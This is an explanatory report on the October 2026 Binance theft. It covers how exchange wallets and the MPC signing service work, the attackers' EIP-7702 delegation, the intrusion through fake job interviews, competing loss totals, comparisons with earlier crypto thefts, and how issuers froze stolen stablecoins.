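# After the $6.3 billion Binance theft: tracing the funds, covering the losses and the industry's response

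## What happened on 29 October 2026 and how exchange wallets work

On 29 October 2026 attackers stole about $6.3 billion in cryptocurrency from Binance, the largest cryptocurrency exchange. The FBI has blamed a North Korean hacking group, and North Korea rejects the charge, according to The Straits Times' *Binance hackers used fake job interview in US$6.3 billion attack* (2026). People buy and sell cryptocurrency through an exchange, and many leave their coins with it. Binance controls the coins its customers leave there and records each customer's balance as an entry in its own books. The thieves therefore took from a common pool rather than from particular accounts, and the loss fell first on Binance, which has promised to cover it.

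Binance took about four hours to shut the thieves out, and other companies could block only some of the stolen coins. Both facts follow from how an exchange stores coins and what kinds of coins were stolen.

### Keys, signatures and wallets

A blockchain is a ledger of transactions that anyone can read, kept in identical copies on many computers. It records amounts by address rather than by name. Each ordinary address has a private key, a long secret number, and anyone who has the key can move the funds at that address by signing a transaction. To sign, software combines the key with the transaction details (the amount, the sending address and the receiving address) and calculates a second number, the signature. Anyone can check that the signature matches the address and the transaction, but nobody can work out the key from it.

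The signature is the only proof of authority that the computers keeping the ledger check, so a transaction with a valid signature goes through whether the owner or a thief arranged it. No bank can reverse it afterwards.

A wallet is the key or keys to one or more addresses, plus the software that signs with them. It contains no coins. Exchanges use two kinds. A hot wallet is connected to the internet, and the exchange pays out withdrawals from it at any hour. A cold wallet keeps its keys on equipment with no network connection, so an intruder on the company's network cannot get at them, but moving funds out is slow because people have to go to the equipment. Exchanges usually keep a working stock in hot wallets and the bulk in cold ones, which limits how much an intruder can take in one night. After the theft, some of Binance's rivals published the share they keep in cold wallets. Binance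 did not answer questions about its hot-wallet safeguards, as the Korean reporter 채 (2026) noted on 6 November in *바이낸스, 핫월렛 안전장치 질문에 침묵…경쟁 거래소는 콜드월렛 비율 공개했다*.

A busy exchange cannot have a person sign each withdrawal, so Binance has a signing service, an internal system that authorises transactions from its wallets when other Binance software requests them. For the Ethereum wallet at the centre of the theft, this service used multi-party computation (MPC). Under MPC, several machines each hold a share of the private key and calculate a signature together without ever combining the shares, so no complete key exists anywhere. The resulting signature looks like any other to outsiders.

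MPC protects well against someone who tries to copy a key, because a single share of the key is useless alone. It protects much less against someone who can send the signing service a request that it accepts, which is how Binance says the theft happened. The service then uses the shares as designed to produce a valid signature, and the thief never sees a key.

### Coins with an issuer and coins without one

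Bitcoin and ether are the native coins of the Bitcoin and Ethereum blockchains. No company issues them or can block them at a given address.

A token, by contrast, is a balance inside a smart contract, a program that runs on a blockchain, and whoever wrote the program decided what it allows. Tether's USDT and Circle's USDC are stablecoins, tokens meant to hold a value of one dollar. Both companies can freeze tokens by blocking the address that holds them. Frozen tokens can't be moved, but freezing them doesn't return them to their owner.

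An issuer can freeze a stolen token only if the token has such a switch. FintecDaily's *深度复盘币安 55 亿美元被盗案* (2026), a Chinese version of an account by the blockchain security firm Blockaid, lists ether, OP and ARB among the stolen assets that no central company could freeze. OP and ARB are the tokens of two networks built on top of Ethereum. When a thief takes a mixture of assets, companies can therefore lock some of them within hours, but only the holder of the key can move the rest.

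### The theft, in order

Binance (2026) published the fullest account from inside the company on 3 November. It includes clock times for the first and last steps. The times in between come from people who read them off the public ledgers. Sources for these include *币安惊魂夜*, in which the Chinese financial journalist 龙 collected several analysts' timelines, and Onchain Diary's single-author blog post *Binance Hack*.

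Shenyu, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency firm Cobo, found traces on the blockchain of the attackers' preparations from 28 October and of two full rehearsals on test wallets. The second rehearsal ended about three and a half hours before the attack on Binance's main Ethereum wallet, which puts its end shortly before 17:00 UTC. This fits well with Binance's own account, quoted in *Fake Interview of Software Engineer Led to Binance Mega-Heist* (Muncaster, 2026), which puts the attackers' final session on an engineer's computer between 17:15 and 19:56. The money began to move nine minutes after that session ended.

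| Time (UTC) | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 20:05 to 20:09 | The attackers move 233.46 million XRP, the coin of the XRP Ledger, out of five hot wallets | Binance |
| No time given | They take about 970,500 SOL from hot wallets on Solana and 44.2 million OP on Optimism | Binance |
| 20:16 | Funds are leaving on Base, another network built on Ethereum | 龙 |
| 20:20 | 18,270 bitcoin leave in a single block | 龙 |
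| 20:20:59 | A transaction reaches Ethereum that hands control of the hot wallet "Binance 14" to the attackers' smart contract | 龙 |
| 20:22 | Funds are leaving on Tron | 龙 |
| 20:24 | One transaction takes 167,464 ether, about 1.6 billion USDT and dozens of other tokens out of Binance 14 | Onchain Diary |
| 20:24 to 20:36 | Ten more hot wallets on four blockchains send funds to the same collecting address | FintecDaily |
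| 23:56 | The last unauthorised transfer, 2,961.9 ether, becomes final | Binance |
| 00:10, 30 October | Binance cancels the attackers' control of Binance 14 | Binance |

The attackers used two methods. For XRP, SOL, OP and bitcoin, Binance describes only the simpler one, in which they had the signing service sign ordinary transfers outside the normal withdrawal process. On Ethereum, they had it sign a standing permission, which they then used to move funds. Blockaid valued the single 20:24 transaction at about $2.5 billion, roughly 40% of the total loss.

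Binance's staff received an internal alert about large transfers early in the theft. The company doesn't say exactly when, but places the alert after the XRP, SOL and OP had gone and before the bitcoin. Greig (2026), in *Binance CEO says ‘months-long campaign’ led to $6.3 billion theft*, values the first group at almost $400 million and the bitcoin at $1.4 billion. So more than nine-tenths of the eventual loss left after the alert. If Binance's order of events is right, though, staff had about a quarter of an hour at most before Binance 14 was emptied.

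Counts of the blockchains involved differ. An analyst who goes by DRK, whose timeline 龙 used, counted about $6.3 billion leaving eight blockchains in about 40 minutes. *North Korea Steals USD 6.36 Billion From Binance*, by TRM Labs, a blockchain analytics firm that traces funds for investigators, lists ten, and the Blockaid account, written while the count was still rising, named six. The 40 minutes matter more than the number of chains. On DRK's count, nearly all the money left within the first hour, although hackers were still making off with crypto nearly four hours after the first theft, as The Straits Times reported. The final 2,961.9 ether amounted to less than 2 percent of the ether that left the Binance 14 wallet at 20:24. The attackers had sent that last transaction earlier, but the network did not make it final until 23:56.

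### Why suspending withdrawals did not stop the outflow

When an exchange suspends withdrawals, its software stops sending customers' payment requests to the signing service. Binance took this obvious first step, but this did not stop the thieves' transfers, which had never gone through the withdrawal process. By 20:21, the thieves also no longer needed the signing service for Binance 14.

The reason is EIP-7702, a feature that Ethereum's developers added in the Pectra upgrade. Ethereum has always had ordinary accounts, which are controlled by whoever holds the private key, and contract accounts, which are controlled by their own code. EIP-7702 lets an ordinary account use a contract's code too. The owner signs an authorisation that names a smart contract, and once the network records it, that contract can act for the account. This is called an EIP-7702 delegation. As 龙 explains, the developers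 meant it as a convenience that lets a wallet bundle several operations into one or have somebody else pay its transaction fees. Ethereum's documentation warns that delegated code may have wide access to the account and that wallets must vet such authorisations strictly.

In this case the contract belonged to the attackers. According to 채 (2026), in *바이낸스 63억 달러 해킹, 노트북이 전부 아니었다…“추가 침투 지점” 확인됐다*, they submitted 50 signed authorisations for Binance 14, and one took effect. Binance wrote that the delegation gave "partial execution rights" over the wallet. "Partial" is hard to reconcile with what happened three and a half minutes later, when a single call to the contract took the ether, the USDT and dozens of other tokens.

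A delegation is an entry on the blockchain, and every computer in the Ethereum network applies it. Binance could therefore have switched off every machine it owned without ending the attackers' access to Binance 14. The attackers used that access again after the first sweep. According to Blockaid, they went through the still-delegated wallet to empty a Binance custody account that was itself a smart contract.

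Only the account can withdraw such a permission. It has to sign a new authorisation that points to the zero address, which has no code behind it, and the network then removes the link. MPC made this slower for Binance. With an ordinary private key, an engineer could have signed the cancellation on a clean computer and sent it. Binance had only key shares spread over several machines, and it had shut down the hot wallet services that normally worked with them. Its team had to devise and carry out a special procedure, which took until 00:10. By then the delegation had been in force for three hours and 49 minutes.

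MPC cannot fully explain the delay, though, because the same MPC wallet had produced the attackers' authorisations that evening and so could sign a message of that type. Binance had not worked out beforehand how to sign one in an emergency, with the usual path compromised or switched off. Greig similarly says the company lost time because it had to develop its procedures on the spot. Nor was the delay due to difficulty finding out what had happened. Working from outside Binance, Blockaid's systems raised an alarm within two minutes of the 20:24 sweep and identified the delegation within 11, but the fix took more than three hours.

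It is unclear how much the delay added to the losses. Binance 14 was empty three and a half minutes after the delegation took effect, and it is hard to imagine even a well-rehearsed cancellation procedure being faster. A quicker cancellation could have protected whatever the attackers took through the wallet later, including the custody account, and any funds that arrived there in the meantime. It would not have protected the bitcoin, XRP or SOL, because EIP-7702 exists only on Ethereum and networks modelled on it. Those assets would have needed an earlier defence, in the rules that determine what the signing service signs. Binance has since added "signing policy coverage" to its review.

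The cancellation is easy to check. When Onchain Diary looked up Binance 14 for its 6 November follow-up post, the address had no code attached, which means no delegation was active.

### How the attackers got in, and how Binance's account of it grew

The attackers reached the signing service by targeting engineers. In June an engineer on the team that runs Binance's wallets installed tampered software. Binance noticed and replaced his computer and credentials, but by then the attackers had learned what his job was and who worked with him. In September a second engineer interviewed for a fake job and ended up with malware on his work computer, which the security software missed. On 20 October the attackers used that computer and an internal AI tool to take over the machines of two wallet engineers. Nine days later they used one engineer's computer and the other's credentials to reach the signing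 service.

Constantin (2026), in *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack*, says the attackers spent five months gaining access, which is right if the count starts with the first break-in. But Binance doesn't describe any access that survived the June clean-up, only knowledge that the attackers kept. Lasting access seems to date from September. This is consistent with an outside estimate from the Security Alliance (SEAL), a non-profit security group, which put the intrusion about eight weeks before the theft, as 채 reported. Binance also counted 57 other suspected North Korean attempts that it detected and stopped in 2026, and these had much in common with the ones that succeeded.

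Binance's first explanation included none of this. In its *Security Incident Update*, dated 02:23 on 30 October, about two hours after the cancellation, the company wrote that the incident might involve one engineer's compromised laptop, which had let an attacker enter an internal service and submit unauthorised withdrawals. Later that day it acknowledged "additional" points of compromise, without saying what they were. By 3 November its account included three engineers and a campaign going back to June, and Richard Teng, the chief executive, was saying publicly that the theft was not the result of "one mistake or one breach". The first version was hedged and not exactly wrong, since the wallet engineer's machine also appears in the later one, but it covered only the end of the attack path. Binance may well not have known the rest a little over six hours after the first transfer.

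Binance wrote on 30 October that it had found no evidence of a leaked private key, and its later report is consistent with that. Blockaid, working from outside the company, concluded that the attackers had a copy of the key to Binance 14. Blockchain records cannot show which account is correct, because a signature made with a stolen key looks the same as one made by a signing service that has accepted a false request. Binance's account is more likely, because TRM Labs' evidence points to the signing infrastructure and, if Binance 14 ran on MPC, there was no whole key to copy. However, the claim that the wallet ran on MPC comes from Binance itself.

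Anyone can check the transfers, the delegation and its cancellation on the public ledgers, but the only source so far for the laptops, the interviews and the signing service is Binance's own report, which it labelled initial. On 24 November, Bulusu (2026) reported in *Binance taps Google’s Mandiant, others for security audit after $6.3bn breach* that Binance had engaged the security firms Mandiant, SlowMist and Verichains to review its security.

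## Measuring the loss and comparing it with earlier thefts

Published totals for the theft range from about $5.9 billion to $6.43 billion. Even the lowest is four times what thieves took from Bybit, another large exchange, in February 2025. Most analysts had treated that theft as the record. The highest and lowest totals differ by more than $500 million, which is more than the entire amount stolen from the exchange Bitget in September 2026. Bitget put that loss at roughly $350 million, according to a Reuters report in The Korea Times, *Binance freezes assets after $6.3 bil. heist, crypto industry's biggest* (2026).

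Early estimates were lower because analysts were still finding transfers. The title of the Blockaid account gave $5.5 billion. Waqas (2026), in *Binance Probes Suspected $5.8 Billion Crypto Hack, $3 Billion Frozen*, reported $5.8 billion by 02:02 UTC on 30 October. Twenty-one minutes later, Binance published its first estimate of around $6.3 billion, and on 3 November it reported about $6.34 billion.

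Three blockchain analytics firms, TRM Labs, Chainalysis and Elliptic, each made their own count of the loss from the public ledgers. EconoTimes' *Binance Probes Wider Breach After Estimated $6.3 Billion Theft* (2026) gives the first two counts, and Radar Digital's *Binance* (2026) gives Elliptic's.

| Total | Counted by | Reported | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5.912 billion | Chainalysis | 31 October | Value at the time of the theft |
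| $6.23 billion | TRM Labs | 30 October | Prices at 00:30 UTC on 30 October |
| About $6.3 billion | Binance | 30 October | First estimate of "total impact" |
| About $6.34 billion | Binance | 3 November | Preliminary, before reconciliation |
| $6.36 billion | TRM Labs | 30 October | Price at the moment of each transfer, ten blockchains |
| $6.43 billion | Elliptic | 3 November | Eleven blockchains |

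All of these are gross figures. None of them subtracts the coins that other companies froze.

### Why the totals differ

TRM Labs' two figures cover the same coins a few hours apart and differ by $130 million purely because prices changed. The difference is only 2% because nearly half of the stolen funds were in stablecoins, whose prices hardly move. According to *How the Biggest Theft in History Happened* (Donnelly, 2026), the attackers took 612.7 million USDT on Tron and 823 million USDC from the custody account, as well as the 1.6 billion USDT from Binance 14, for a total of about $3 billion in stablecoins. If those held their value, the other coins must have fallen by about 4% to bring the total down by 2%. That is reasonably close to the market decline that night, when bitcoin and ether each fell by a little more than 3%, as The Korea Times reported.

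TRM Labs and Chainalysis must have counted different transfers, because their totals differ by about $450 million even though both firms valued the coins at the time of the theft. They may have covered different numbers of blockchains. Elliptic covered eleven and TRM Labs ten, which could explain why Elliptic's total is $70 million higher, but Elliptic could also have included a few more addresses on the ten blockchains they share.

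An outside analyst also has to decide which addresses belong to Binance and which payments from them were thefts. This is difficult when a wallet pays customers around the clock. Donnelly found that 24 seconds after the attackers emptied Binance 14, a second hot wallet, Binance 16, sent them 28,000 ether in between small customer withdrawals. An analyst who missed that payment would understate the loss by about $61 million.

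The total also depends on when it was counted. The attackers took the 823 million USDC in two transfers after the main sweep, so a count that stopped at the sweep would have been more than $800 million too low. Binance's own systems then kept paying into the emptied wallet, but the final 2,961.9 ether was worth only about $6.5 million, so late transfers probably made very little difference to later counts.

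Obscure tokens add a smaller uncertainty. The sweep of Binance 14 took 63 kinds of token besides ether. Analysts value such holdings by multiplying the number of tokens by the last market price, but for a thinly traded token that price may hold only for small trades. By 3 November Binance had replaced 98% of the affected assets and was still buying the "more illiquid" remainder. If that 98% is a share of value, the remaining tokens came to about $130 million.

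Binance's estimate of $6.34 billion is the most useful figure for its loss because the company can compare each outgoing payment with its own records of what customers asked for, which no outside firm can do. Binance has an interest in how large the loss looks, but TRM Labs' count from public data is within 0.3% of Binance's figure. The estimate may still change with reconciliation and market prices, according to EconoTimes' *Binance Traces $6.34 Billion Theft to Months-Long Intrusion Campaign* (2026).

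### The same coins a month later

Crypto prices fell sharply in November, so later reports about the money are easy to misread. The table below shows the value of four of the disclosed amounts at the end of October and on 1 December.

| Coins taken | End of October | 1 December | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18,270 bitcoin | $1,395 million | $1,111 million | −20% |
| 167,464 ether (Binance 14 sweep only) | $365 million | $285 million | −22% |
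| 233.46 million XRP | $292 million | $222 million | −24% |
| About 970,500 SOL | About $100 million | $71 million | About −29% |
| Together | About $2,150 million | About $1,690 million | About −21% |

The October prices for bitcoin and ether, $76,368 and $2,178, are the 30 October lows that The Korea Times reported. The XRP value is from 2 November, in The Defiant's *Binance Attacker Splits $292 Million in XRP Across Six Wallets* (2026), and works out at $1.25 a coin. The SOL value is the roughest because it comes from Greig's combined value of almost $400 million for the stolen XRP, SOL and OP. Subtracting the XRP leaves a little over $100 million for SOL and OP together. The December prices come from the ticker on Basis Desk's *ADGM Sets 6-Week Asset Handover in $6.3B Binance Hack* (2026): $60,791 for bitcoin, $1,704 for ether, $0.9489 for XRP and $73.37 for SOL.

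These coins lost about $460 million in value in a month, though their number didn't change. That loss is roughly equal to the difference between the TRM Labs and Chainalysis figures. If the other stolen tokens fell by a similar percentage and the stablecoins kept their value, everything taken on 29 October would have been worth about $5.6 to $5.7 billion on 1 December.

Binance still bore most of the cost at the higher prices, because it had bought or set aside nearly all the replacement coins by 31 October. The thieves lost money when prices fell, to the extent that they kept coins without a fixed value. The FBI saw them converting the stolen assets mainly into ether, EconoTimes reported, and ether fell about as much as bitcoin.

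The fall in prices also distorts the percentage frozen. Most of the frozen money is in stablecoins, so the roughly $2.85 billion frozen by 3 November is 45% of the original total but about 50% of the total at December prices. An article that uses the December total could report progress even though nobody had frozen anything more.

### Where it ranks among crypto thefts

Valued in dollars at the time of each theft, the Binance theft is the largest crypto theft on record by a wide margin. Some first-day reports were cautious. Matthews (2026), in *World’s biggest crypto exchange hit by record $6.3 billion hack*, wrote that it "could be" the biggest crypto heist ever, while TRM Labs called it the largest on record.

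On 21 February 2025, thieves took ether and tokens that represent ether from a Bybit cold wallet. They had tampered with the Safe{Wallet} interface that Bybit's staff used to approve transfers, so the staff gave the thieves control of the wallet by approving what looked like a routine payment. Chainalysis put the loss at $1.4 billion, TRM Labs at $1.46 billion and the FBI at about $1.5 billion. The FBI attributed the theft to TraderTraitor, its name for a North Korean theft campaign, as EconoTimes' *TRM Labs Links $6.3 Billion Binance Theft to North Korea-Linked Hackers* (2026) notes.

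Before Bybit, one of the largest thefts was from Ronin, a bridge that let players of the game Axie Infinity move coins between Ethereum and the game's own blockchain. In March 2022 attackers obtained five of the nine keys that approved its transfers and took 173,600 ether and 25.5 million USDC, worth about $620 million. The single sweep of Binance 14 took almost as much ether as the entire Ronin theft. DMM Bitcoin, a Japanese exchange, lost about 4,503 bitcoin, worth $308 million, in May 2024. The FBI blamed North Korea for both thefts. It said the DMM attackers got in by posing as a recruiter and sending a coding test to an engineer at the company that supplied DMM's wallet software. Binance described a similar method two years later.

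The Mt. Gox theft differs in that it went on for years. Mt. Gox was a Tokyo exchange that had once handled most of the world's bitcoin trading. Thieves had been stealing from it since 2011, and the exchange either missed the losses or hid them. When it filed for bankruptcy in February 2014, about 850,000 bitcoin were missing, worth more than $450 million. It later found some 200,000 of them in an old wallet. Many of the coins were worth far less when they were taken than they were at the time of the bankruptcy.

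The ranking changes considerably when the stolen coins are valued at 1 December 2026 prices. The list then also includes the exchange Bitfinex, which lost 119,754 bitcoin in August 2016, when they were worth only about $72 million.

| Theft | Coins | Dollars at the time | Same coins on 1 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mt. Gox, 2011–2014 | About 650,000 bitcoin never found by the exchange | More than $450 million, including the 200,000 it found | About $39.5 billion |
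| LuBian, 2020 | About 127,400 bitcoin | About $3.5 billion | About $7.7 billion |
| Bitfinex, 2016 | 119,754 bitcoin | About $72 million | About $7.3 billion |
| Binance, 2026 | Bitcoin, ether, stablecoins and others | $6.34 billion | About $5.6 to $5.7 billion |
| Bybit, 2025 | About 515,000 ether and ether-linked tokens | $1.46 billion | About $0.9 billion |
| Ronin, 2022 | 173,600 ether and 25.5 million USDC | About $620 million | About $0.3 billion |
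| DMM Bitcoin, 2024 | About 4,503 bitcoin | $308 million | About $0.3 billion |

At today's prices, the Binance theft ranks no higher than fourth. Old bitcoin thefts rank higher on this measure because a bitcoin stolen in 2016 is now worth about a hundred times as much, while a stolen USDT is still worth a dollar. Today's prices are a fair measure of what the victims would have had if they had kept their coins. The dollar value at the time of the theft is a better measure of the size of the crime, or of how much the thief could have spent soon afterwards.

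Neither column shows how much the thief kept, which can be far less than the amount stolen. In 2022 a hacker created 2 million BNB, the token that Binance launched, worth around $570 million. Binance intervened, and the hacker left with about $115 million, according to Matthews. Lists of the largest thefts often use the $570 million figure. Subtracting the $2.85 billion frozen by 3 November reduces the $6.3 billion Binance theft to about $3.5 billion, which is still more than twice the full amount stolen from Bybit.

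The loss also exceeds a normal year of crypto theft. TRM Labs counted $2.9 billion stolen in nearly 150 attacks in 2025, less than half of what was taken from Binance in one evening. Chainalysis has a higher total for 2025, more than $3.4 billion (Garcia, 2025, *North Korea stole a record amount of crypto—again*). This may partly be because it also tracks thefts from individuals, of which it counted 158,000 that year. By Chainalysis's figures, which put the Binance loss lower, the theft was about 1.7 times the 2025 total.

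Donnelly calls the theft the largest on record "of anything". This seems right for burglary, robbery and hacking, where the usual comparison is the roughly $1 billion in cash that Saddam Hussein's family removed from Iraq's central bank in 2003. The claim doesn't hold if fraud is included, because investment frauds such as Bernard Madoff's have cost their victims more.

### The LuBian bitcoin

It is not entirely clear which earlier theft held the record before the Binance theft. In August 2025 the analytics firm Arkham announced that someone had taken about 127,400 bitcoin in December 2020, worth about $3.5 billion at the time, from LuBian. LuBian was a Chinese bitcoin mining pool, a group of miners who combine their computers and share what they earn. Nobody reported the theft when it happened. LuBian had apparently generated its private keys with too little randomness, so an attacker could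 guess them by trial and error.

If that was a theft, the record before October 2026 was $3.5 billion, not $1.5 billion. The main analytics firms don't seem to have counted it that way. Chainalysis' report of December 2025 and TRM Labs' *North Korea Stole 76% of All Crypto Hack Value in 2026* (2026) both came out after Arkham's announcement and listed Bybit as the largest hack in history.

There are reasons to leave the LuBian loss out of the comparison. In October 2025 US prosecutors moved to confiscate about 127,000 bitcoin from Chen Zhi, the head of a Cambodian conglomerate, whom they accused of running forced-labour scam compounds. Analysts matched those coins to LuBian's. The coins had sat almost untouched for years, which would be unusual for a thief, and prosecutors did not explain how the US government gained control of them. A Chinese state cybersecurity centre then accused the US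 government of carrying out the 2020 hack. The loss may have been an outside theft, an inside job or something else, and no victim has publicly given a full account.

The Binance theft is the largest on record, valued in dollars at the time of each theft, whether or not LuBian counts. If LuBian counts, the Binance loss is less than twice the next largest. If it doesn't, the Binance loss is more than four times the next largest. After subtracting the frozen coins, the Binance and LuBian losses are about equal.

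### The share of assets held

For customers, the size of a theft matters less than the share of the exchange's assets it represents. Binance reported about $162.8 billion in assets under custody in its 2025 annual report, so $6.34 billion is about 3.9%. The share on the day of the theft was probably a little different, since the custody figure is from the year before and both prices and deposits had changed. The assets would have had to halve for the share to reach about 8%. Spread over Binance's 335 million registered users, the loss comes to about $19 each.

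By this measure, the theft is far from a record. Bybit lost about 7% of the roughly $20 billion it said it held for customers. Bitfinex lost enough to cut every customer's balance by 36%. Arkham estimated that LuBian lost over 90% of its bitcoin, and Mt. Gox first reported losing nearly everything. Matthews wrote that the Binance theft put hundreds of millions of people's money at risk, which was true only in that nobody outside the company could be sure that night how far the attackers had got.

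The share largely determines whether an exchange survives. Mt. Gox went bankrupt over a sum that Binance could have paid out of its reserves. DMM Bitcoin, whose loss in dollars was about a twentieth of Binance's, borrowed and raised money to repay its customers, then announced in December 2024 that it would close. Bernardo Brites, who runs the payments company Trace Finance, told Reuters after the Binance theft that he expects users to leave small and medium-sized exchanges because those couldn't cover a large hack. The relative sizes of these losses support his reasoning, although it would be strange for the biggest theft on record to send customers to the biggest exchanges.

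### North Korea's running total

TRM Labs estimated in spring 2026 that North Korean groups had stolen more than $6 billion in cryptocurrency since 2017. Adding TRM's figure of $6.36 billion for the Binance theft brings the total to more than $12 billion, about half of it taken in one evening. The Bitget theft would add a little more if North Korea was also behind it, as Donnelly says.

The theft is also more than three times the amount attributed to North Korea in 2025, its highest earlier year. TRM Labs attributed 64% of the value stolen that year to North Korea, and Chainalysis attributed about 59%. Because the two firms started from different totals, these percentages give similar amounts, $1.9 billion and $2.0 billion respectively.

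TRM Labs' figures for North Korea's share of all crypto hack losses were already climbing:

| Year | North Korea's share |
|---|---|
| 2020 and 2021 | Under 10% |
| 2022 | 22% |
| 2023 | 37% |
| 2024 | 39% |
| 2025 | 64% |
| 2026, through April | 76% |

North Korea's 76% share came from two thefts in April totaling $577 million. The attackers took $285 million from Drift Protocol, a trading platform on Solana, and $292 million from KelpDAO, an Ethereum service whose bridge they had fed false data. Those figures imply about $760 million in losses worldwide through April. With Binance added, North Korea's share for 2026 would be about 97% if there had been no other thefts since April. Other thieves would have had to take nearly $600 million after April to bring that share below 90%.

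A few very large thefts dominate these shares, so they are a poor guide to how often North Korea attacks. TRM Labs noted in the spring that the number of attacks had not risen and that the groups were choosing richer targets. The estimates also add up thefts from different years, each valued at the prices of the time, and they count what the groups took, which can be far more than the North Korean government ever gets to spend. Without the $2.85 billion frozen by 3 November, the running total would be about $9.5 billion. All of this depends on the FBI and the analytics firms being right about who robbed Binance.

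## Freezing the stolen tokens

Tether and Circle froze about $1.8 billion in stolen stablecoins within 40 minutes of the sweep of Binance 14. By 3 November, companies had frozen $2.85 billion in all, but returning frozen money to its owner takes far longer than freezing it.

### How an issuer freezes a token

A freeze starts when someone tells the issuer that an address holds stolen tokens. *Behind Binance Hack, a Reckoning Over Who Controls Crypto* (Weeks and Kharif, 2026) reports that on 29 October Tether and Circle acted on requests from Binance and the US government. Analytics firms also send warnings. TRM Labs alerted other companies to the stolen funds through its Beacon Network.

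The issuer then checks the claim. Its staff can trace the tokens back to the victim on the public ledger. They also need to know whether the address belongs only to the thief or to a business that holds other people's money, such as an exchange, because freezing the address would lock those people's funds too.

If the claim holds up, the issuer sends a transaction to the token's smart contract that adds the address to a blocklist. Only keys the issuer has assigned to this job can do so. The contract checks the list whenever somebody tries to move tokens and rejects any transfer out of a listed address. The thief still has the private key and can sign transfers, but he can't sell the tokens, swap them, deposit them at an exchange or redeem them for dollars. He can still spend any ether at the same address.

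The issuer blocks an address rather than particular tokens. Any tokens the thief has already sent elsewhere stay usable until the issuer blocks the new address too. Each blockchain has its own copy of the token contract with its own blocklist, so an issuer may have to repeat the work on several networks while the thief keeps moving the funds.

Nobody can freeze bitcoin or ether this way on their own blockchains, because neither has a token contract that could carry a blocklist. Taking coins from a thief would require most of the thousands of independent operators who keep the ledger to install new software. Ethereum's operators did this once, in 2016, about a month after an attacker drained an investment fund called The DAO. A minority refused and kept the old ledger running as a separate blockchain, Ethereum Classic. An exchange can still refuse to release stolen bitcoin that someone deposits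 with it, because the exchange then controls the private key.

### Who froze what

Novaknown's *Binance's $6.36bn Hack* (2026) passes on TRM Labs' list of the first night's freezes, which has the most precise times.

| Time (UTC) | Who | What they froze | Time after the 20:24 sweep |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21:01 | Tether | 971.1 million USDT in the main receiving address | 37 minutes |
| 21:04 | Circle | 823 million USDC | 40 minutes |
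| 22:01 | Ripple | 40.5 million RLUSD | 1 hour 37 minutes |
| 22:10 | World Liberty Financial | 27.8 million USD1 | 1 hour 46 minutes |
| 00:08, 30 October | Arbitrum's Security Council | 8,426 ether and 74.6 million ARB | 3 hours 44 minutes |

Tether's first block came 56 minutes after the first XRP left Binance. A Secret Service official quoted in the Justice Department's *United States Files Action to Recover More Than $1 Billion in Cryptocurrency* (2026) made the response sound faster, saying investigators had identified and frozen funds "within minutes of the hack". Detection probably accounts for little of the 56 minutes, since Blockaid's systems had raised an alarm within two minutes of the sweep. The rest was presumably spent reaching the right people, checking addresses and approving the transactions.

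Tether later froze more USDT, but sources disagree on the total. The Korea Times reported the company's figure of nearly $1.57 billion, while Novaknown put it at about 1.77 billion USDT. The lower figure fits the other evidence better. The attackers took about 2.21 billion USDT in all. By Novaknown's account, they sold about 325 million and put another 360 million into two lending platforms, JustLend and Aave, which would leave about 1.53 billion for Tether to block. Tokens in a lending platform such as JustLend are hard for an issuer to freeze because the platform pools its depositors' tokens, and blocking the pool would freeze everybody's.

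Weeks and Kharif write that Tether froze more than $1.5 billion in 30 minutes. Those 30 minutes can't have started at the sweep, because the first block came 37 minutes later. If they started at that first block, the timing roughly agrees with EconoTimes' *Tether and Circle Froze About $2.4 Billion in Binance Theft Funds* (2026), in which TRM Labs' Ari Redbord says that Tether and Circle had blocked about $2.4 billion within roughly the first hour.

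The 823 million USDC that Circle froze matches the amount the attackers took from Binance's custody account, so Circle seems to have frozen practically all of it. *How Circle and Tether Froze Billions From the Binance Hack* (Chowdhary, 2026) gives the same amount. By mid-November Circle's total was about $1.1 billion. *Binance Hack: US Moves to Recover $1.1 Billion* (Marquez, 2026) reports that US prosecutors are now claiming USDC at 36 addresses on 18 blockchains. Binance lost coins on only ten or eleven blockchains, so the thieves probably moved some of this USDC between networks after the theft or bought it with other stolen coins.

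Yi He, Binance's co-founder, said that Ripple had frozen roughly $200 million. The frozen tokens were RLUSD, Ripple's dollar stablecoin. The attackers had also taken nearly $300 million of XRP, the token Ripple is best known for, but Ripple could not freeze it because XRP has no issuer with a blocklist. The stolen XRP was still in an attacker's address at the end of October.

The amount is also doubtful. TRM Labs counted 40.5 million RLUSD frozen and another 48 million that the thieves had sold before the freeze. Together these are worth less than $90 million, so Yi He's figure of $200 million must include something else or be wrong. TRM's lower figure is safer because it includes a time and a number of tokens.

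**World Liberty Financial**, which has links to Donald Trump and his family, worked with the custodian BitGo to freeze its stablecoin, USD1. Yi He put the total at $27 million in stablecoins and about $2 million in World Liberty's own tokens. At 22:26 World Liberty also froze USD1 that was still in the compromised Binance wallet. The thieves controlled that wallet, so blocking Binance's own address was the only quick way to protect the tokens.

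**Arbitrum.** Arbitrum, the network behind the ARB token, has a Security Council, a committee with emergency powers that can freeze ether on the network. Nobody can do this on Ethereum itself, where the thieves kept most of their ether. Ether on Arbitrum is a balance in Arbitrum's own ledger, backed by ether held in contracts on Ethereum, and whoever can rewrite those contracts can reassign the balance. According to 品傳媒's *幣安提案Arbitrum DAO 取回遭凍結8,426枚ETH與ARB* (2026), the council temporarily changed one of them, the Inbox contract, to move the coins out of the thieves' address without their signature, and then changed it back. The coins were worth about $30 million.

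### Adding up the freezes

Published totals for the frozen tokens range from $2.54 billion, which Binance reported at 23:35 UTC on the first night, to more than $3 billion. The named freezes account for most of that range. The table gives three versions of the total in millions of dollars, counting each stablecoin as one dollar.

| Who | Companies' and Binance's first figures | TRM Labs, 00:30 UTC on 30 October | With Circle's total as of 23 November |
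|---|---|---|---|
| Tether | 1,570 | 1,770 | 1,570 |
| Circle | 823 | 825 | 1,170 |
| Ripple | 200 | 41 | 41 |
| World Liberty Financial | 29 | 28 | 29 |
| Arbitrum's Security Council | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| **Sum** | **2,652** | **2,694** | **2,840** |

TRM Labs' total of about $2.7 billion is the sum of the amounts on its list. The companies' figures add up to nearly the same total, but this is partly a coincidence, because they are $200 million lower for Tether and about $160 million higher for Ripple.

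If Circle had made most of its extra freezes by 3 November, the third column comes within $10 million of the $2.85 billion that Binance reported that day. If it hadn't, Binance must have been counting several hundred million dollars from elsewhere, most likely coins that exchanges had intercepted. Binance described the funds as "frozen or intercepted", which fits either explanation. It said the figure was subject to reconciliation and price changes.

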